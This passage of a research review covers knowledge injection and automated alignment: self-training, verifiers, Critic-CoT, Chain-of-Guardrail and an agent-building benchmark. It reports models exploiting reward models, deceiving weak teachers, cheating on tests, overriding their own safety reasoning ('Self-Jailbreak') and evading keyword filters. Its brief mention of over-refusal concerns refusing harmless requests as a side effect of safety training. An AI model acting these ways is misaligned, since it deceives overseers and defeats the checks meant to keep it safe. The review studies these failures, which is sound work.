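| Paraphrases in varied styles | 93.7% | 63.7% | 25.3% |
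| Paraphrases, with one-step questions and answers | 92.0% | 65.7% | 32.3% |
| Paraphrases, with one-step questions, reasoning and answers | 97.3% | 74.0% | 49.3% |

Repeating a sentence in training gave the model nearly perfect recall of it but had little other benefit. Varying the wording helped the model use the fact to answer other questions, and examples of one-step reasoning helped with three-step problems. The score of 49.3% on three-step questions about new facts is not far below the 55.3% that the original model scored on facts it already knew. Association followed a similar pattern. On three-step questions that mixed new and old facts, the model scored 5.0% after repetition and 38.0% after training with written reasoning.

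The advantage depended on the prompt, though. When the prompt's three examples gave only answers, the version trained with written reasoning scored 24.0% on three-step questions about new facts, while the version trained by repetition scored 27.3%. The researchers tested only one model and two kinds of reasoning step.

These results are compatible with those of Ren and colleagues, who trained on each question only three times, in one wording. A model has a much better chance to learn from twenty exposures in varied wordings.

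Other researchers have also found that new facts are easier for models to recite than to use. In *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025), even the best models scored below 2% on indirect questions about updated facts after continued pretraining. Newer tests also check for side effects. *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?* (2025) includes questions on whether a model retains old facts after learning new ones. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) tests for the opposite problem, outdated facts that persist. It samples several answers to each question and counts a failure if the old fact appears in any of them.

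Some results are more hopeful. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), models first memorised pairs of names joined by a meaningless marker. After further training on properly worded prompts for a small share of the pairs, they could apply the wording to the rest. Sometimes a single well-chosen prompt was enough. In *Data Doping or True Intelligence?* (2025), Jan, Ali and colleagues conclude that training tasks teach facts more effectively when they require deeper engagement with the material.

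*Structure-aware Domain Knowledge Injection for Large Language Models* (2025) combines the two kinds of training. The method sorts specialist texts by topic for continued pretraining, then uses fine-tuning to teach the model to apply that structure to practical problems. It outperformed other knowledge-injection methods on tests that included medical questions. Because the method uses both steps, these results do not show that instruction tuning alone could have added the facts.

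## Can alignment keep up when people can no longer label the data?

Ren and colleagues found that a model could improve by training on its own answers, even wrong ones. Cao, Lu and colleagues surveyed the wider question of how far models can be aligned without people supplying the examples in *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, which they posted in June 2024 and revised that September. Cao is the first of three authors with equal credit.

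### The trouble with human labels

Developers have mostly aligned models with two kinds of human-made data. The first is instructions paired with good responses, as in instruction tuning. The second is preference data, for which a person picks the best of several responses to the same instruction. Both are expensive because they need careful annotators.

The authors argue that more money would not solve the problem. Models already write better responses than many annotators, so developers need costlier experts and gain less from each example. People's judgements also become less reliable as models overtake them. Someone who cannot follow two proofs cannot reliably say which is correct, and a model trained on such judgements might learn to write proofs that merely look right. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the task of supervising systems that may be more capable than their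 supervisors.

This argument is stronger for some tasks than for others, because a person who cannot write a proof may still judge well whether a reply is rude.

The survey's proposed answer is automated alignment, which needs an alignment signal that requires little human labelling and still works as models improve.

### Four sources of signal

The survey groups methods by the source of their training signal, starting with the model itself. Suppose a model attempts the same maths problem 40 times and 25 of those attempts give the answer 12. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the most common answer is more likely to be right than the answer from a single attempt. Developers can train the model on the reasoning that led to 12, even if they don't know the true answer.

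The authors call the assumptions behind such methods inductive biases. Besides the link between confidence and correctness, they discuss models' ability to criticise their own work, learn from examples in a prompt, split a hard task into easier ones, and improve by playing against themselves. In each case the developer uses more computation to get better answers, then trains the model to give them directly.

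Overconfidence is a danger here. Pretrained models often estimate fairly well how likely they are to be right, but alignment training tends to distort these estimates. Repeated self-training can also push probabilities to extremes, so if 12 was the wrong answer, the model becomes more confident in it.

A model can also learn by imitating another model. To make LLaMA-GPT4, researchers had GPT-4 respond to a set of instructions and trained the smaller LLaMA on the responses. The teacher's ability limits this method, and the trained model picks up the teacher's biases. Researchers have therefore tried having weak models teach strong ones. In an experiment the survey cites, Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 and adjusted the training to encourage GPT-4 to be confident in its own answers. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5,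 which was far above its teacher but below its own best performance.

Feedback from a separate model is the most established approach. People compare a limited number of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences, then scores new responses during reinforcement learning. Some developers have a language model make the comparisons too, and the survey cites work in which this did at least as well as human comparisons. However, a model trained too hard against a reward model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, so its scores rise while its responses get worse.

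Finally, the signal can come from an environment. CodeRL, like ScaleBox, runs a model's programs on test cases and uses the results in training. The survey also includes in this category robot simulations, simulated social discussions and public consultations on AI principles. Simulations leave out much of real life, and most of the consultations had involved no more than a few thousand people.

The four categories overlap. Constitutional AI, in which a model revises and compares responses using written principles, appears in three of them. The categories also reveal little about how much human work remains, since a reward model built on human comparisons relies on people far more than a vote among a model's own answers does.

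Later surveys of neighbouring fields divide the subject differently from Cao's. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) separates changes to the model from changes to the software around it, such as its memory and tools, before considering the learning signal. *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) follows the stages of collecting, organising and training on data, and its discussion of related surveys does not mention Cao's. The argument about human labels has lasted better than the categories. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that human feedback may become too uninformative to improve models that match or exceed people.

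### Why might it work?

Cao and colleagues ask three questions about the mechanisms behind these methods, beginning with what alignment training does to a model. Most of the research they review suggests that it changes how a model responds more than what it knows. In one comparison, training mainly shifted the probabilities of words that set the style and barely changed those of words that carried knowledge. Ren and colleagues' experiments also support this view. But training in a specialist field can improve performance in that field, and Cao and colleagues leave open what happens in coding and mathematics. This matters because a weak signal may be enough to bring out an ability the model already has but is less likely to create a new one.

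The second question is why a model's feedback on its own work should help when the same model made the mistakes. The survey finds no agreement. Some researchers think models have knowledge that they can use to check an answer but not to produce one. Others think the ability to give feedback is a by-product of learning to follow instructions. Sceptics point out that models sometimes do worse at reasoning after correcting themselves, and that they favour longer answers and their own when judging.

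The common explanation for why a weaker model can supervise a stronger one is that pretraining has already given the stronger model broad abilities, which limited supervision can draw out. The survey cites a model that its developers aligned using 16 written rules, and others that did well on hard tasks after training on easy ones. These cases show that such generalisation happens, but not when it will fail. The authors say that its limits are unknown and that most methods still need a weak model that is itself well aligned.

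### Alignment without the safety problem

The survey says that human oversight remains crucial in automated alignment to keep AI systems within ethical and social limits, but it gives far more space to reducing human work than to how that oversight would operate.

The survey explicitly counts all post-training as alignment in a footnote. By this definition, a model that gets better at arithmetic by voting among its answers has become better aligned. Someone worried about safety would instead want to know, for example, whether the model would behave well when nobody could check its work.

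*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey by another team, warns that systems trained on rewards may manipulate those rewards. The post announcing it divides the field into learning from feedback, behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, assurance (which includes studying how models work internally) and governance. Cao's survey mainly covers the first of these areas. It mentions safety risks, including an experiment in which strong models deceived weak teachers to earn higher rewards, and the possibility that self-play makes agents more deceptive. But much of its evidence that automated alignment works is better scores on ordinary tasks, which are weak evidence about those risks.

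### Teaching a model to criticise itself

In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the self-criticism that the survey had found unreliable. Cao is the third of ten authors, and three of the others worked at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company.

The method uses maths problems with known answers to find good criticisms automatically. A model writes a solution, and a critic checks each step. If the solution is wrong, the critic must find a faulty step, and a rewrite from that step must reach the correct answer. If the solution is right, the critic must find no fault. The researchers discard criticisms that fail these tests and train on the rest. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the criticisms in the first stage. In the second stage, the newly trained model criticised its own solutions, with a stronger model taking over when it repeatedly failed.

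The team trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct and tested it on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and MATH500, which contains harder competition problems.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 89.6% | 50.4% |
| Original model, most common of 96 answers | 94.1% | 62.2% |
| Trained model, one answer | 91.7% | 57.6% |
| Trained model, with repeated self-correction | 93.3% | 57.8% |
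| Trained model, most common of 96 answers | 94.8% | 64.6% |
| The same, after the critic removes suspect answers | 95.4% | 66.6% |

Learning to criticise made the model better at solving problems on its first attempt, which accounts for nearly all the gain on MATH500 without voting. Correcting its answers afterwards added only 0.2 points. Voting among the original model's answers raised the score more than training and self-correction together, but it required generating 96 answers.

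The critic was unreliable. On GSM8K it caught 58.2% of the wrong solutions, and nearly half of the solutions it flagged were correct. When a version trained to rewrite solutions but not to criticise them tried to correct itself, its score on MATH500 fell from 55.4% to 49.8%, as the sceptics in the survey would expect.

Zheng and colleagues also checked whether the model was just copying GPT-4 Turbo's solutions. Training on those solutions instead gave 90.7% on GSM8K and 48.0% on MATH500, so copying does not explain the improvement. The method still depends on known answers, and the authors leave open how to find good criticisms without them.

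### Self-training since the survey

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) suggests that a model must already be fairly good at a task before it can teach itself. The researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 models on logic puzzles about two or three people, without giving them correct answers, and tested them on puzzles with up to eight. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, barely improved, from 7.8% to 8.4%. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by 31.2% relative to its starting accuracy, and the 12-billion-parameter model did almost as well as a 27-billion-parameter model without this training. The researchers estimate that a model needs to start with about 30% accuracy, because below that the errors in the training data it generates outweigh the useful signal. The training and test puzzles were of the same kind, so the gains may not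 carry over to other tasks.

Measured results provide a stronger signal. In *Learning to Self-Evolve*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to edit the instructions and other context it works from, and rewarded each edit by how much it improved performance. On database queries and general knowledge questions, the trained model did better than systems that used GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make the edits. This is a clear success for automated signals in tasks where a program can score the answers.

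### Automatic checkers

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2024) address scoring in *Search, Verify and Feedback*, on which Cao is fourth of eleven authors. They argue that developers should put their effort into building automatic checkers, or verifiers, instead of collecting more human-labelled data, an approach they call "verifier engineering". The paper is a framework and a review, with no new experiments.

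In this process, a model produces candidate responses, verifiers assess them, and their assessments are used to train the model or help it improve its current answer. A verifier may be a program, such as one that runs code or checks a formal proof, or another model. It may judge a whole response or one step of it, and return anything from a pass or fail to a written critique. Programs are consistent but inflexible. For example, rewording can get harmful text past a keyword filter. Models handle more varied cases but make less predictable errors.

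No single verifier covers everything, so the framework combines them. In slightly simplified notation:

R(s, a | g) = F(R₁(s, a | g), …, Rₙ(s, a | g))

Here g is a goal, such as correct code, s is the text so far, and a is the next piece of text. Each numbered R is one verifier's score, and F combines the scores into a single reward. Training aims for the highest expected total reward across the goals.

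Guan and colleagues argue from learning theory that several weak verifiers can together be reliable, which requires their errors to differ. If every verifier is a language model that is biased toward long answers, combining them will not remove the bias. They also cite evidence that a verifier's test scores are only weakly related to how well models perform after training with it, so developers may struggle to tell which verifiers are good. In ScaleBox, the same laboratory later tried to improve one kind of verifier with custom checking programs.

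### Safety in a model's reasoning

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, apply self-correction to safety in the narrower sense. They study Self-Jailbreak, in which a model's reasoning recognises a risk and then overrides that judgement. To measure how common this is, they gave reasoning models 2,000 prompts from a safety test and had other models judge the reasoning and the responses. Self-Jailbreak occurred in nearly 80% of the unsafe responses from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and in 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1. Most often, the reasoning treated a warning as enough to make the response acceptable.

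The training method, Chain-of-Guardrail, has the model repair its own reasoning. In one version, the model keeps the part that recognises the risk and rewrites what follows. In the other, it keeps all of its reasoning and adds a check at the end. Training on this second version skips the faulty steps so that the model does not learn to repeat them. The team built the training data from 15,000 harmful requests and compared the results with those of earlier methods, the safest of which was SafeKey.

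| Qwen3-32B | Average on five safety tests (lower is safer) | Average on four reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 39.81 | 85.77 |
| SafeKey | 9.61 | 75.00 |
| Chain-of-Guardrail, added check | 9.88 | 83.57 |
| Chain-of-Guardrail, rewritten reasoning | 6.13 | 84.91 |

The main advantage is that the model kept nearly all its reasoning ability. The safety gains were less consistent. SafeKey was safer on the smaller Qwen3-8B, scoring 9.40 against 11.46 for rewritten reasoning. It was also safer on the hardest safety test with Qwen3-32B, scoring 10.40 against 17.07. The main comparison also leaves out whether the model became more likely to refuse harmless requests, a common side effect of safety training.

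### Agents that build agents

The survey ends with the hope that models might eventually do alignment research themselves, leaving people to evaluate their proposals. The Meta-Agent Challenge tests a related skill, building other agents. Lu and colleagues, with Cao as seventh of eleven authors, gave AI agents 12 or 24 hours to write another agent, then tested that agent on hidden questions in mathematics, science or programming. While writing it, the AI agents could measure their progress on a separate set of questions.

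Each combination of model and subject had three runs. Only five of the 39 combinations beat the human-built baseline's average, and four of those used Claude models. In mathematics, science and competitive programming, the baseline was a minimal agent with standard prompts, so most of the AI-built agents failed to improve on a simple design.

Results also varied widely between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built science agents that scored 56.5%, 58.5% and zero. Several of the zeros in the study came from agents that ran out of time without saving their partial answers. The best agents for reasoning tasks were simple and relied on voting among many answers, which is the survey's first example of an alignment signal.

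The newest models in the test date from the first half of 2026, and progress was fast even within those six months. On long command-line tasks, agents built by Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 26.2%, while those built by Opus 4.7 averaged 39.3%, above the human-built baseline of 32.6%.

An automatic auditor flagged five runs for attempted cheating, but the researchers' safeguards prevented any of the attempts from raising a test score. In a separate trial designed to provoke cheating, the auditor agreed with a human reviewer on all eight runs. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

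This kind of work is relatively easy to check because it has a hidden test with correct answers, which alignment research rarely has. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a model's safety. AI systems doing this research could make systematic errors that nobody notices. Relying on trial and error to correct them would be dangerous, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to release a misaligned system before they found the mistake. The paper suggests supervising such tasks better, for example by splitting them into parts that people can check, and training on easier tasks in ways that carry over reliably to harder ones. Cao and colleagues had listed both approaches among their hopes for automated alignment in 2024,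 and had said that neither was well understood.
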